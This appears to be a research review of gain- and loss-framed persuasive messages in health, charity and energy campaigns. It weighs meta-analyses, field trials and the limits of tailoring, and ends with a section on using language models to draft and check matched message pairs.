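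The researchers expected the loss frame to work better. On a five-point scale, average intention to get vaccinated was 4.0 after loss-framed messages, 3.9 after gain-framed messages and 4.0 after no message. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about whether the frame would matter in a message that works. Intentions also had limited room to rise, since they were already high and 58% of participants said they had received the vaccine when it was recommended to them.

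The messages did affect some of the beliefs that might lead to vaccination. People who read gain-framed messages rated their need for the vaccine at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for loss-framed messages and 3.4 for no message. They also saw fewer obstacles to getting vaccinated than people who read nothing. These two changes would push intentions in opposite directions. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the experiment was small and involved many comparisons.

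### The COVID-19 trial and the cost in anxiety

The best test of intentions is *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022), which used data collected from 15,929 people in 84 countries and 48 languages between April and September 2020. The researchers worked through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run the same study in many places. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* (Buchanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) describes the data from the wider project.

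Every participant read the same four recommendations: stay at home, go only to necessary shops, wear a mask in public and isolate after exposure to the virus. Above these was either a gain-framed message, that following the steps could protect them and others, or a loss-framed message, that not following the steps could endanger them and others. The researchers wrote three versions of each message so that the result would not depend on one wording. They also worded the later instructions to match the frame.

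| Outcome | Effect of the loss frame compared with the gain frame |
|---|---|
| Intention to follow the advice | 0.03 points higher on a seven-point scale; d = 0.03, not significant |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals | 0.01 points higher on a seven-point scale; not significant |
| Support for stronger government powers | 0.04 points higher on a seven-point scale; not significant in the main analysis |
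| Asking for more information | 1.2 percentage points lower; not significant in the main analysis |
| Anxiety | 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale; d = 0.25, significant |

The interval for intentions runs from −0.01 to 0.07, and even the upper end would be a very small advantage for the loss frame. One weakness is that the average intention was 6.47 out of 7, which left most people little room to move up the scale. But support for the policies was not bunched at the top, and the frame made little difference there either. The trial's only measure of an actual choice was whether participants asked for more information at the end. It did not measure whether they later wore masks or stayed at home.

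The effect on anxiety was much clearer. A random reader of a loss-framed message would report more anxiety than a random reader of a gain-framed one about 57% of the time. The effect is close in size to the d of 0.22 for negative emotion in the meta-analysis discussed earlier. It was also larger than the 0.20-point difference in anxiety between people who had been personally exposed to COVID-19 and people who had not.

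That comparison probably makes the effect sound more serious than it was. Participants rated their anxiety while the framed message was still on the page, and nobody checked whether the anxiety lasted. Average anxiety was below the midpoint of the scale in both groups. Still, if two messages persuade equally well and one makes people more anxious, a health agency has a reason to prefer the other. That reason is stronger if the agency sends repeated messages to millions of people, provided that the anxiety doesn't wear off as people get used to the messages.

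### Trials in which both messages worked

In the hepatitis A experiment, neither frame did better than no message. Two field trials are more informative because they measured behaviour and because both frames did better than the alternative.

Sallis, Harper and Sanders (2018), in *Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations*, tested messages on 1,085,322 people who had just renewed their vehicle tax or registered for a driving licence on the British government's website. For four weeks in 2013, the site showed them one of eight pages, in rotation, inviting them to join the organ donor register. The control page had only the invitation, and the other seven added a persuasive message.

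| Message | Completed sign-ups |
|---|---|
| Invitation alone | 2.3% |
| "Three people die every day because there are not enough organs." (loss frame) | 3.0% |
| "You could save or transform up to 9 lives as an organ donor." (gain frame) | 2.8% |
| Would you accept a transplant? If so, please help others (reciprocity, paraphrased) | 3.1% |
| Thousands of people who see this page sign up every day (social norm, paraphrased) | 2.8% |
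| The same social norm message with a photograph of smiling people | 2.1% |

The loss-framed message produced a sign-up rate about 0.2 percentage points higher than the gain-framed one did, or about 250 extra sign-ups among the roughly 136,000 people who saw each page. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small (r of about 0.005). Adding either message to the invitation made a bigger difference than choosing between them. So did adding the photograph, which lowered the social norm message's sign-up rate by about 0.7 points.

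Even the 0.2 points may have nothing to do with the frame. One message mentions three deaths a day across the country, while the other mentions up to nine lives that a single donor could save or transform. Only one addresses the reader as "you". Sallis and colleagues acknowledge these differences and explain that the messages had to be accurate and avoid distressing people waiting for a transplant. The trial is good evidence about which of these messages to put on a website, but weaker evidence about gain and loss frames in general.

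The loss-framed message worked by getting more people to click the "join" button. Among those who clicked, the share who completed the form was about the same as on the control page. The reciprocity message also got more people to click, and those who clicked were somewhat more likely to complete the form. Counting only clicks would have made the two messages look equally good.

*Evaluating gain and loss-framed mobile messaging to improve maternal health service uptake* (Duguma, Gutema and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, which enrolled 588 pregnant women from around 21 rural health posts in Ethiopia and followed them for most of a year. The researchers randomly assigned seven posts to gain-framed text messages, seven to loss-framed messages and seven to usual care. Women in the first two groups received 39 messages, timed to the stage of their pregnancy. In the table, the first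 figure in each pair is for women's earlier pregnancies and the second is for the pregnancy in the trial.

| Service used | Gain frame | Loss frame | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one antenatal visit | 86% → 90% | 91% → 94% | 86% → 76% |
| Skilled care at the birth | 68% → 86% | 73% → 89% | 83% → 61% |
| Postnatal visit within seven days | 65% → 74% | 59% → 73% | 58% → 45% |

Use of care was much higher with either set of messages than in the control group. In the statistical models, the odds of having skilled care at the birth were more than seven times as high with either frame. But much of the contrast comes from the fall in the control group, which the messages can't have caused. Duguma and colleagues suggest that use fell because earlier health campaigns had ended. They also report that some communities penalised women for giving birth at home, which could have affected the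 groups unequally. After publishing their plan, they changed one of the main outcomes from eight antenatal visits to at least one.

The trial provides even less evidence about which frame is better. Duguma and colleagues conclude that loss frames worked better for antenatal visits and gain frames worked better for skilled care at birth and postnatal care, but they never formally tested one frame against the other. The final percentage for skilled care at birth was actually higher in the loss-framed group.

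The number of women also overstates the evidence. Women who use the same health post tend to behave alike, so 28 women at one post provide less information than 28 women from different places. The researchers had planned for a within-post correlation of 0.003, but the estimates for these three services were between 0.41 and 0.47. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per post and ρ is the correlation. With 28 women per post and a correlation of 0.47, the divisor is 13.7, so 196 women provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. The margin of error on a comparison between the frames is then more than 20 percentage points, far larger than any of the differences in the table.

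### Charity, energy and advertising

The average effect in *The Relative Effectiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages in Charity Advertising* is as close to zero as any in this field. Its confidence interval runs from −0.061 to 0.064, and removing two unusual results raises the average only to 0.03, which is still not significant. It made no difference whether the appeal was for money or organs. The result is much the same as in health, even though the benefits of a donation go to someone else. Frames might have little effect in health because people have fixed views about their own bodies or are used to hearing warnings, but neither explanation applies as easily to charity.

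Studies of environmental behaviour often report an advantage for loss frames, as Skoric and colleagues did for plastics. Some test something stronger than a message. In *Pro-Environmental Incentives and Loss Aversion* (2020), households had an incentive to save electricity that benefited the environment but brought them no money. The incentive worked especially well when the researchers presented it as a potential loss to the environment, and households in that group used 5% less electricity than a control group.

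Unlike a leaflet, an incentive makes the consequence depend on what people do. It can also set a clear reference point, which a leaflet may not. People who are told they already have a benefit, and will forfeit it if they use too much electricity, know exactly what they stand to lose. Success with loss-framed incentives is therefore weak evidence that loss-framed wording would work alone.

Other field trials on energy compare gain-framed messages only with each other. Bär, Feuerriegel and colleagues, in *Message framing to promote solar panels*, tested four messages with a Dutch online retailer and 26,873 of its customers. Two messages were about money, stressing either savings or earnings, and two were about the environment, stressing either lower emissions or more green electricity. All four increased the share of customers who made a serious commitment to buying panels. In the fourfold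 scheme introduced earlier, savings and lower emissions are bad outcomes avoided, while earnings and green electricity are good outcomes obtained. None of the messages warned customers what would happen if they did not buy panels, so the trial cannot show whether gain frames beat loss frames.

Researchers have only recently begun to test some of the simplest environmental messages in everyday settings. Signs asking people to turn off the lights are common, but *Reducing Light Use With Gain-and Loss-Framed Prompts* (2026) describes its field experiments as the first to test signs that focus on the energy gained or lost.

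### Why single studies look more impressive

Many individual studies of framing report large effects, some in favour of gain frames and some in favour of loss frames, yet the average effects are near zero. Some of this variation may be real, with different frames suiting different audiences. But small samples and selective publication would produce the same pattern even if the frame had the same tiny effect on everyone.

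The studies in O'Keefe and Jensen's prevention review averaged 233 participants. If researchers split 233 people equally between two messages and the true difference is a d of 0.06, roughly the average in that review, the observed difference has to be at least 0.26 to reach statistical significance, more than four times the true one. Only about 7% of such studies would reach significance, and around one in ten of those would favour the wrong frame. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see effects that are all much too large and that contradict each other.

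Flexible analysis makes this worse, because a researcher who finds no overall difference can check whether one appears among women, anxious people, or those who read the message in red. With five independent checks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. The HPV studies contain many results that hold only for a subgroup, and other teams would need to replicate these before a campaign relied on them.

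To limit this problem, Dorison and colleagues took the unusual steps of registering their analysis plan in advance and then running hundreds of alternative analyses that other researchers might reasonably have chosen. The frame had a statistically significant effect on intentions in only 13% of these analyses. A team that had run just one of that 13% could have published a significant effect, although it would have been less than 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. By contrast, loss frames increased anxiety in all 162 analyses that examined it.

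Reviewers test for publication bias, but the tests have limits. Jiang and colleagues found no evidence of bias using Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report systematically different effects from larger ones, as they would if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. However, the test has little power with eight studies and almost none with the three that measured attitudes. It is also designed to detect a lopsided pattern. In framing research, a significant result in either direction is interesting enough to publish, so the missing studies may be those with results in the middle. Their absence would leave the average roughly correct and the pattern symmetrical, but would make the effect of framing look more variable than it is.

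There is a hint of publication bias in research on charity. The meta-analysts found tentative signs of a slight gain-frame advantage in the published studies, which supplied 32 of the 40 effects, but not in the full set. Gallagher and Updegraff included only published studies, so a similar bias could have inflated their average for prevention behaviour too.

Larger experiments would help more than better statistical corrections. An experiment needs about 4,400 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.06. The COVID-19 and organ donation trials were big enough. The hepatitis A experiment had fewer than 200 people per frame. Satybaldiyeva and colleagues judged that sufficient because they assumed a d of 0.5, about eight times what they could have expected from O'Keefe and Jensen's review of prevention.

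## Can the frame be matched to the audience?

Matching can work in principle, and experiments that fit messages to people's motives report larger effects than experiments that compare a gain frame with a loss frame. But the results vary widely between studies. Tailoring the frame also helps a sender very little unless people differ a lot in how they respond to it and the sender can predict those differences.

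Framing can affect individuals even when its average effect is near zero. Suppose half of an audience responds better to gain frames, by 0.36 standard deviations, and the other half responds better to loss frames, by 0.24. The average is a gain-frame advantage of 0.06, about the same as in O'Keefe and Jensen's review of prevention. The average would also be 0.06 if everyone responded slightly better to gain frames. Sending different frames to different people would help only in the first case.

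Researchers can't easily tell these audiences apart in an ordinary experiment because each person reads only one version, so nobody knows how that person would have responded to the other. Instead, they measure a trait and check whether the difference between the frames' effects changes with people's scores on it. If it does, the trait is called a moderator.

### Which traits might matter?

| Trait | How researchers measure it | Prediction |
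|---|---|---|
| Regulatory focus | Agreement with statements about pursuing good outcomes and, separately, about avoiding bad ones | Promotion-focused readers respond to messages about good outcomes, prevention-focused readers to messages about bad ones |
| Sensitivity to reward and threat | Questionnaires about how eagerly people chase rewards and how much they worry about mistakes or criticism | Gain frame for people sensitive to reward, loss frame for people sensitive to threat |
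| Involvement | Ratings of how important, interesting and relevant the subject is to the reader | Gain frame for low involvement, loss frame for high |
| Confidence in one's ability to act | Agreement with statements about being able to do what the message recommends | Loss frame for confident readers |
| Perceived risk | Ratings of how risky the recommended act seems | Gain frame if the act seems safe, loss frame if it seems risky |

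Matching a message to a reader's regulatory focus differs from matching it to their sensitivity to reward and threat. According to Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, regulatory focus theory predicts that promotion-focused people attend to whether good outcomes happen. Such a reader should respond to both "your skin will stay smooth" and "you will miss the chance to keep your skin smooth", although the first is gain-framed and the second loss-framed. Regulatory focus can therefore guide which outcome a writer mentions, but not which frame to use. The theory about reward and threat does determine the frame, because it predicts that people sensitive to reward notice both good outcomes obtained and bad outcomes avoided, which are the two forms of the gain frame.

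Experiments often blur this distinction. *Applying Gain or Loss Framing in Promotional Email Messages* notes that some researchers pair gain frames only with promotion and loss frames only with prevention. If prevention-focused readers prefer the loss-framed message in such a study, it may be only because they care more about avoiding burns than about having smooth skin.

A person can also score high on both promotion and prevention, which Catellani and colleagues measured on separate seven-point scales, and regulatory focus theory then gives no clear advice. In their statistical model, regulatory focus affected how hopeful or calm the messages made people feel, which in turn affected how involved they were and how deeply they thought about the messages. The trial assigned the four forms of message at random, which is a sound way to collect data for choosing among them. To show that the choices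 help, researchers would need another trial that compares the form chosen for each person with one form sent to everyone.

The prediction about involvement goes back to a 1990 experiment by Maheswaran and Meyers-Levy on a diagnostic blood test. Loss frames were more persuasive than gain frames for people with high involvement, and the reverse was true for people with low involvement. One explanation is that people who care about a subject examine the message more closely, while others rely on a quick impression.

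*Applying Gain or Loss Framing in Promotional Email Messages* tested this prediction on 109 members of an online network for agricultural educators, who read a gain-framed or loss-framed invitation to a real lecture. Involvement did not significantly change the effect of the frame. However, only 84 of them answered the involvement questions, and they did so after reading the invitation, which could have influenced their answers. The estimate also had a wide 95% confidence interval. With each extra point of involvement, the difference in attitudes between the frames could have changed by −0.12 to 0.72 points on a seven-point scale.

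Involvement alone accounted for about 26% of the variation in people's intentions to attend. A trait can therefore predict well who will act without helping to choose which frame to send them. Marketing data may have the same limitation, since a list of keen customers doesn't identify those who respond well to loss frames.

The main evidence for matching the frame to readers' confidence is a 2010 study of skin-cancer detection by van 't Riet and colleagues. A loss frame strengthened intentions more than a gain frame did, but only among people who felt able to act. This makes sense if a warning is useful only to people who think they can do something about it. But the message may also change how confident people feel. Readers of the loss-framed invitation to the lecture scored slightly higher on confidence than readers of the gain-framed one, though the difference was not quite significant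 (p = 0.07). In a study of Vietnamese farmers, gain frames produced higher confidence than loss frames. A sender who wants to match the frame to confidence should therefore measure it before sending any message.

Perceived risk is the weakest candidate for matching the frame to the audience. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) call the evidence for it mixed at best, and Cox and colleagues' experiment with the imaginary lotion produced the opposite of the predicted result.

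### What 702 tests of matching found

The largest review of matching, by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, combined 5,251 effects from 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message designed to fit a motive, such as a value, a goal or a regulatory focus, and others read a message that fitted it less well or not at all. The review left out perceived risk because it is a belief about an act rather than a motive.

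| Comparison | Average advantage of the matched message (r) |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.20 |
| Frames matched to the person | 0.15 |
| Other features of a message matched to the person | 0.17 |
| Frames matched to the situation, including motives the experimenter induced | 0.22 |
| Any matched message against one that conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.30 |
| Any matched message against a generic one | 0.17 |

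The r of 0.15 for frames matched to the person is the result most relevant to tailoring. It is equivalent to a d of about 0.30, so a randomly chosen reader of a matched message would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the comparison message about 58% of the time. An r of 0.15 is nearly twice the largest average difference between gain and loss frames in the large reviews, which is Gallagher and Updegraff's r of 0.083 for prevention behaviour.

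Some of this advantage may come from the choice of outcome. For regulatory focus, the review's examples group gain with non-gain messages and loss with non-loss messages. This separates good outcomes from bad ones, but each group contains both gain-framed and loss-framed messages. The 0.15 figure therefore applies to a broader kind of matching than choosing between "if you do" and "if you don't".

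The higher figure for situations isn't really evidence for tailoring. In many of those experiments, the researchers first put people in a certain state of mind, for instance with a task about hopes or duties, and then showed them a matching message. The average effect of matching was r = 0.22 when experimenters induced the motive or tied it to a product, 0.17 when they measured it, and 0.14 when they inferred it from group membership, such as nationality. A campaign can't usually give people a task before they read a leaflet, but it can put a theme such as safety or growth in the message itself, and it could then send everyone the same message.

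Nearly all the measurements of attitudes and intentions took place on the day people read the message, and 64% of the experiments used students. In direct comparisons between messages, the average r was 0.21 for attitudes, 0.19 for intentions and 0.18 for behaviour that researchers observed, but only 0.08 for behaviour that people reported themselves. The figure for reported behaviour may be low partly because it includes many trials on quitting smoking, which is hard whatever the message.

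Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign of publication bias overall. However, many of the interactions, the usual evidence that different people need different messages, were only just statistically significant, which can be a sign of flexible analysis. The review also excluded a Facebook experiment by Matz and colleagues that is often cited in support of targeting by personality. The experiment was large enough to outweigh the other studies, and its very uneven groups suggested that people had not been assigned at random.

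### Why a good average may not be dependable

A confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies. A campaign planner also needs to know how far the effect might be from that average next time, which is what a prediction interval shows. A 95% prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of similar future studies. It is roughly

average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

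where SE is the uncertainty about the average and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. As studies accumulate, SE shrinks towards zero, but τ does not. Thousands of studies could pin down the average precisely and still leave the next result hard to predict.

O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated both intervals for 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, using data from 1,149 studies. For gain and loss frames, the average r was 0.016, with a confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.035 and a prediction interval from −0.149 to 0.180. This implies a τ of about 0.08. If the true effects follow a bell curve, around 42% of future comparisons would favour the loss frame, even though the average slightly favours the gain frame.

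The usual response is to look for the conditions under which each frame works. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether that helps by recalculating the averages under one condition, and then under two at once. One combination was satirical humour shown to people with little involvement in the subject. They required at least ten effects for each average.

| Conditions specified | Averages calculated | Median average r | Prediction intervals that include effects in both directions |
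|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.10 | 93% |
| One | 93 | 0.07 | 97% |
| Two | 214 | 0.06 | 99% |

The medians somewhat understate how much moderators can help, because they average a condition that strengthens an effect with one that weakens it. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore also looked at the most favourable condition for each choice. Specifying one condition typically raised r by 0.06, and specifying two raised it by 0.07. Conditions with larger effects tended to have less consistent ones.

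They therefore argue that specifying conditions does not make effects dependable. Knowing that an audience is highly involved, for example, might shift the expected result slightly, but the topic, the wording and many other things still vary between studies. If those matter more than the condition, the next study could still favor either frame.

O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine one condition, and only nine had enough to examine two together. Nearly two-thirds of the averages for two conditions came from two topics: one-sided versus two-sided arguments, and descriptions of victims. Most of the conditions were also easy for a reviewer to code from a published report. They accept that subtler conditions, or combinations of three or more, might do better.

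A reader's motives are a subtler moderator, but experiments that match messages to those motives have the same problem. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues report an average effect of 0.20, with a prediction interval from −0.375 to 0.662. On their figures, roughly a quarter of true effects would be negative, meaning the matched message persuaded people less than the comparison message did.

### The case for matching

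Supporters of matching can fairly reply that most reviews of framing tested the wrong moderator. Those reviews sorted studies into prevention and detection, a distinction that relates to how risky an act might seem, not to what the reader wants. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also point out that although some matched messages will backfire, others will work far better than average, so a sender who tests them on a small scale first can keep the good ones. An average r of 0.20 is also large for a change of wording.

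They don't recommend matching everywhere. They argue that if 90% of a population shares the same motive, one message written for the majority could do almost as well at a lower cost. Language models make the variants cheaper to write, but the sender still has to find out who should get which.

Some of the apparent benefit of matching may be the harm done by a bad mismatch. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) tried to separate the two in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* In an experiment with 689 American adults, messages inviting people to volunteer were less persuasive the more they conflicted with the reader's own reasons for volunteering. In a second experiment, with 1,101 people, showing liberals a political appeal to conservative values, or the reverse, reduced persuasion more than a matching appeal increased it, compared with a neutral message. A neutral message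 may therefore be better when a sender isn't sure what a reader values.

Neither experiment tested gain and loss frames, and the lesson may not apply to them. An appeal to the other side's values can offend people, whereas a promotion-focused reader may just find a loss-framed message about sunscreen uninteresting.

### How much could tailoring the frame add?

The calculation below is illustrative, and its inputs are assumed, not measured. For each person, let D be how much more the gain frame would persuade them than the loss frame would, in standard deviations. Suppose D follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The gain frame would then be better for 62% of people and the loss frame for 38%.

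A sender who gives everyone the gain frame already has the right message for the 62%. The loss frame would have persuaded the other 38% more, by 0.14 standard deviations on average. Under these assumptions, choosing the better frame for every person would therefore add at most 0.38 × 0.14, or about 0.053 standard deviations, averaged over the whole audience. If about half of all readers follow the advice, an increase of that size would mean two to three more people in every hundred following it.

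Real senders have to guess D from a trait. Let μ be the mean of D, σ its standard deviation and ρ the correlation between the trait and D. The best guesses, one for each person, then have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s = ρσ. If the sender uses the loss frame whenever the guess is below zero, the average benefit over sending everyone the gain frame is

s × φ(μ/s) − μ × Φ(−μ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it that lies below a given point. With perfect knowledge, ρ = 1 and s = 0.20, which gives the 0.053 above. With a trait that correlates 0.3 with D, s = 0.06 and the benefit is 0.06 × 0.242 − 0.06 × 0.159, or about 0.005. That is less than a tenth of the ceiling, and amounts to roughly one extra person in 400.

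The benefit is so small because the trait rarely changes which frame a person should get. Only the 16% of people with the most extreme scores should get the loss frame. Splitting the audience in half and sending the loss frame to everyone in the lower half would be worse than not tailoring at all, because even that half does slightly better with the gain frame, by 0.012 on average.

Other assumptions give different answers.

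| Mean of D | Standard deviation of D | Benefit of perfect knowledge | Benefit of a trait that correlates 0.3 with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.131 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.024 |

Tailoring helps more when people differ more, when neither frame has an advantage on average, or when the predictor is better. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 would raise the benefit from 0.005 to 0.024. Doubling the spread would have the same effect, because the two affect the benefit only through their product. One way to get a better predictor is to use several traits at once. In experiments that made the comparison directly, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found that messages matched to more characteristics worked better than messages matched to fewer, with an average r of 0.16.

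Nobody knows how much framing effects vary among people within an audience. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval implies that average effects differ between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the d scale, close to the 0.20 assumed here. But that figure describes differences between studies, including their topics and wording, and people within one audience could differ by more or less.

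The published results on matching suggest a larger benefit than 0.005. If matched frames beat mismatched ones by a d of 0.30, the audience could be split like the one described earlier, with one half at 0.36 and the other at −0.24. A sender who could tell the halves apart would gain 0.24 on the second half, or 0.12 overall. With the smaller d of 0.15 that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found for reported behaviour, the overall gain would be 0.045. By contrast, a trait that correlates 0.3 with D in the main illustration implies a matching effect of only about 0.05.

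The lower estimates seem safer for a campaign meant to change behaviour, since the larger ones rest mostly on same-day questionnaire answers and partly on the choice of outcome. Settling the matter would take large experiments. If the main illustration is right, researchers who split readers into high and low scorers would need about 13,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting that the trait matters.

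## Can language models write framed messages to order?

Language models can write gain-framed and loss-framed messages on request, and a thousand short ones can cost less than ten cents. It is less clear how often the two versions differ only in their frame, because most studies have tested whether model-written health messages are clear, accurate and convincing in general. Most also used models released between 2020 and 2023. Newer models follow instructions far better, so failure rates measured on the older models are a poor guide to what a model would do in late 2026.

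### From a prompt to a set of candidates

The prompt should state the behaviour, the audience, the frame and the facts that the model may use. Take folic acid, a vitamin that lowers the risk of serious defects in a baby's brain and spine. Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for health message generation*, explain that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) recommends at least 400 micrograms a day, especially in early pregnancy, and that the defects can form before a woman knows she is pregnant. A prompt based on these facts might read:

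"Write 20 pairs of text messages that encourage women who are planning a baby to take folic acid every day. In each pair, one message should say only what happens if the reader takes it, and the other only what happens if she doesn't. Keep the outcome, tone and length the same. Use no more than 160 characters per message, and no facts except the ones below."

Supplying the facts matters because a model may otherwise make them up. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 to write messages about COVID-19 vaccines. The model's training text ended in 2019, before the pandemic, and one of its messages described an approved nasal spray called the "CAIV-19 vaccine", which doesn't exist.

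*Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development in SMS Health Care* (Harrison, Lapteva and Bibin, 2024) includes a full prompt for writing text messages that encourage people with type 2 diabetes to take their medication. The researchers told GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023, to act as a diabetes specialist, gave it style rules, described a behaviour change technique such as action planning, and asked for 25 messages that used it. They repeated this for 46 techniques, which produced 1,150 messages for seven cents. They needed more than 300 attempts and about $10 to get the prompt right.

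A sender could replace the technique in this prompt with a gain or loss frame, but would have to check that the other instructions suit both frames. Harrison and colleagues asked for "friendly and positive" messages, an instruction that suits a gain frame better than a loss frame. If the model follows it more closely in one frame than in the other, the two versions will differ in tone as well as frame.

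The next step is to discard unsuitable candidates. A short program can measure length and reading level, but someone has to check the claims against a reliable source. Lim and Schmälzle generated 600 folic acid messages with Bloom, an open model from 2022, and drew 60 at random. They rejected messages with false claims, sources they couldn't verify, references to foreign health bodies, or recipes, and kept 30. They also tidied the text, for example by deleting unfinished sentences.

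Models can also help choose among the remaining candidates. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) describes using them to generate, evaluate and repeatedly refine framings, using "framing" to mean wording and context in general. It also proves that, if the sender has already fixed which information to reveal, finding the best framing is computationally intractable, and small errors in estimating a framing's effect can misdirect the search. Such errors are a serious problem for gain and loss frames, because the average difference between them is small and an error in the model's scores could easily exceed it.

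### Checking a gain/loss pair

Here is a plausible pair for the folic acid campaign.

| Frame | Message |
|---|---|
| Gain | Planning a baby? If you take folic acid each day, your baby will be less likely to have a brain or spine defect. |
| Loss | Planning a baby? If you don't take folic acid each day, your baby will be more likely to have a brain or spine defect. |

The messages have 112 and 118 characters, so both fit into a single text. They name the same outcome, and neither contains a fact or an emotive word that the other lacks. A common measure of reading level, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, gives the American school year a reader needs to have reached:

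grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Both messages come out at about 4.3, well below the eighth-grade limit that Harrison and colleagues set.

A model could easily write two good messages and still spoil the comparison between them. A checker should catch changes to the loss-framed version such as these.

| Fault | Change to the loss-framed message | Why it matters |
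|---|---|---|
| Mixed frames | Adds "Taking it will protect your baby." | Readers now see a gain frame too |
| Added fact | Adds "These defects can form before you know you're pregnant." | Readers get an extra reason to start now |
| Stronger emotion | Changes "a brain or spine defect" to "a devastating brain or spine defect" | Any effect may come from fear of a worse outcome |
| Different length | Adds a sentence on where to buy folic acid | Readers get practical help that the other group lacks |

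When a sender asks a model to improve messages one at a time, the model can make them more emotional. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) told ChatGPT to make existing vaccine messages "more interesting". The rewrites had more exclamation marks and more urgent phrases, such as "Don't wait!" If a sender revised only the loss-framed message in a pair this way, it might be more persuasive because of the added urgency rather than the framing.

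Software that counts positive and negative words can't reliably identify a message's frame. Both folic acid messages, for example, mention a defect, and they differ only in "don't" and the switch from "less" to "more". A person or a capable model has to read the sentence and work out which act leads to which outcome.

As with the sunscreen messages, the gain-framed and loss-framed versions make separate claims, so the checker has to verify both. A woman who already gets enough folic acid from fortified food may face no extra risk if she skips the tablets, so the loss-framed message is too strong for her. "If you don't get enough folic acid" would be more accurate, but then the gain-framed message should say "if you get enough" to match.

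If the sender puts a poor example pair in the prompt, the model could also copy its flaws. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a pair about staying at home to protect Britain's National Health Service. The gain version ends with "people will live" and the loss version with "people will die". The clauses match, but the pair also replaces a good outcome with a frightening one. A model that imitated it might write a folic acid pair that contrasts a healthy baby with a disabled one.

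### How often did models follow their instructions?

Karinshak and colleagues counted a message as usable if, without any editing, it was accurate, relevant and clearly meant to persuade. Harrison and colleagues checked only length and reading level.

| Model and instructions | Requirement | Messages that met it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with a simple prompt | Usable without edits | 4 of 30 (13%) |
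| GPT-3, with two example messages in the prompt | Usable without edits | 16 of 52 (31%) |
| GPT-3 version designed to follow instructions | Usable without edits | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5, diabetes messages | No more than 160 characters | 1,034 of 1,150 (89.9%) |
| GPT-3.5, diabetes messages | Eighth-grade reading level or below | 688 of 1,150 (59.8%) |
| GPT-3.5, diabetes messages, ignoring the word "medication" | Eighth-grade reading level or below | 928 of 1,150 (80.7%) |

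Adding examples raised the share of GPT-3's messages that were about COVID-19 vaccination from 40% to 88%. But the share that was accurate fell from 73% to 58%, perhaps because the longer messages contained more factual claims. Thirteen of the 52 messages broke off mid-sentence because they reached the length limit, so the model did somewhat better than 31% on complete messages.

Harrison and colleagues emphasise the 80.7% figure for readability because people who take diabetes medication know the word "medication". That is reasonable, but the lower figure describes the messages as written. The word also has a large effect on the score. Replacing "medication" with "pills" in a 15-word sentence saves three syllables and lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/15, or about 2.4. The researchers treated "medication" as irreplaceable, but the messages were about drugs taken by mouth, so "pills" would often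 have worked.

Nobody checked whether all 1,150 messages were safe or made sense for their recipients. One group was supposed to give feedback on the results of taking medication. GPT-3.5 wrote lines such as "Great job!" and "Keep up the good work!" without any information about whether the patient had taken it. A nurse would probably notice this problem, which a length filter can't detect.

The researchers tested indirectly whether the messages reflected the techniques. They used software to turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists with those for human-written diabetes messages covering 31 of the same techniques. In 67% of cases, the matching technique was among the five closest. Guessing would give about 16%, so the instructions influenced the content. But the test compares groups of messages, so it can't show that any particular message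 used its technique correctly.

These pass rates matter more when a sender needs pairs. If 60% of messages meet a requirement and the two halves of a pair pass or fail independently, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of pairs will pass. The figure should be higher when the halves share most of their words. Even so, a sender who wants 20 good pairs should generate many more and discard those that fail. Almost all the extra effort is in checking them.

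*Inoculation* messages, which prepare people to resist later persuasion, were a harder test. A good one warns readers that someone will challenge their view, then raises and rebuts some likely arguments. For *The Ability of ChatGPT to Aid in the Rapid Development of Inoculation* (2025), researchers spent ten weeks in autumn 2023 coaching ChatGPT-4 with 29 prompts and 21 published examples. ChatGPT's warnings were often vague questions, and it never rebutted more than two arguments. It kept using navigation metaphors after the researchers told it to stop, and its messages were too difficult for a general audience. It also misreported word counts, labelling one 92-word passage as 303 words.

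Some of these faults may have come from the prompting. The researchers acknowledge that their prompts confused the warning in a message with the feeling of threat it should produce. The model also had to keep following many instructions over a long project, whereas a gain/loss pair needs only a few sentences. The false word counts are still a good reason to measure length with a program instead of asking the model.

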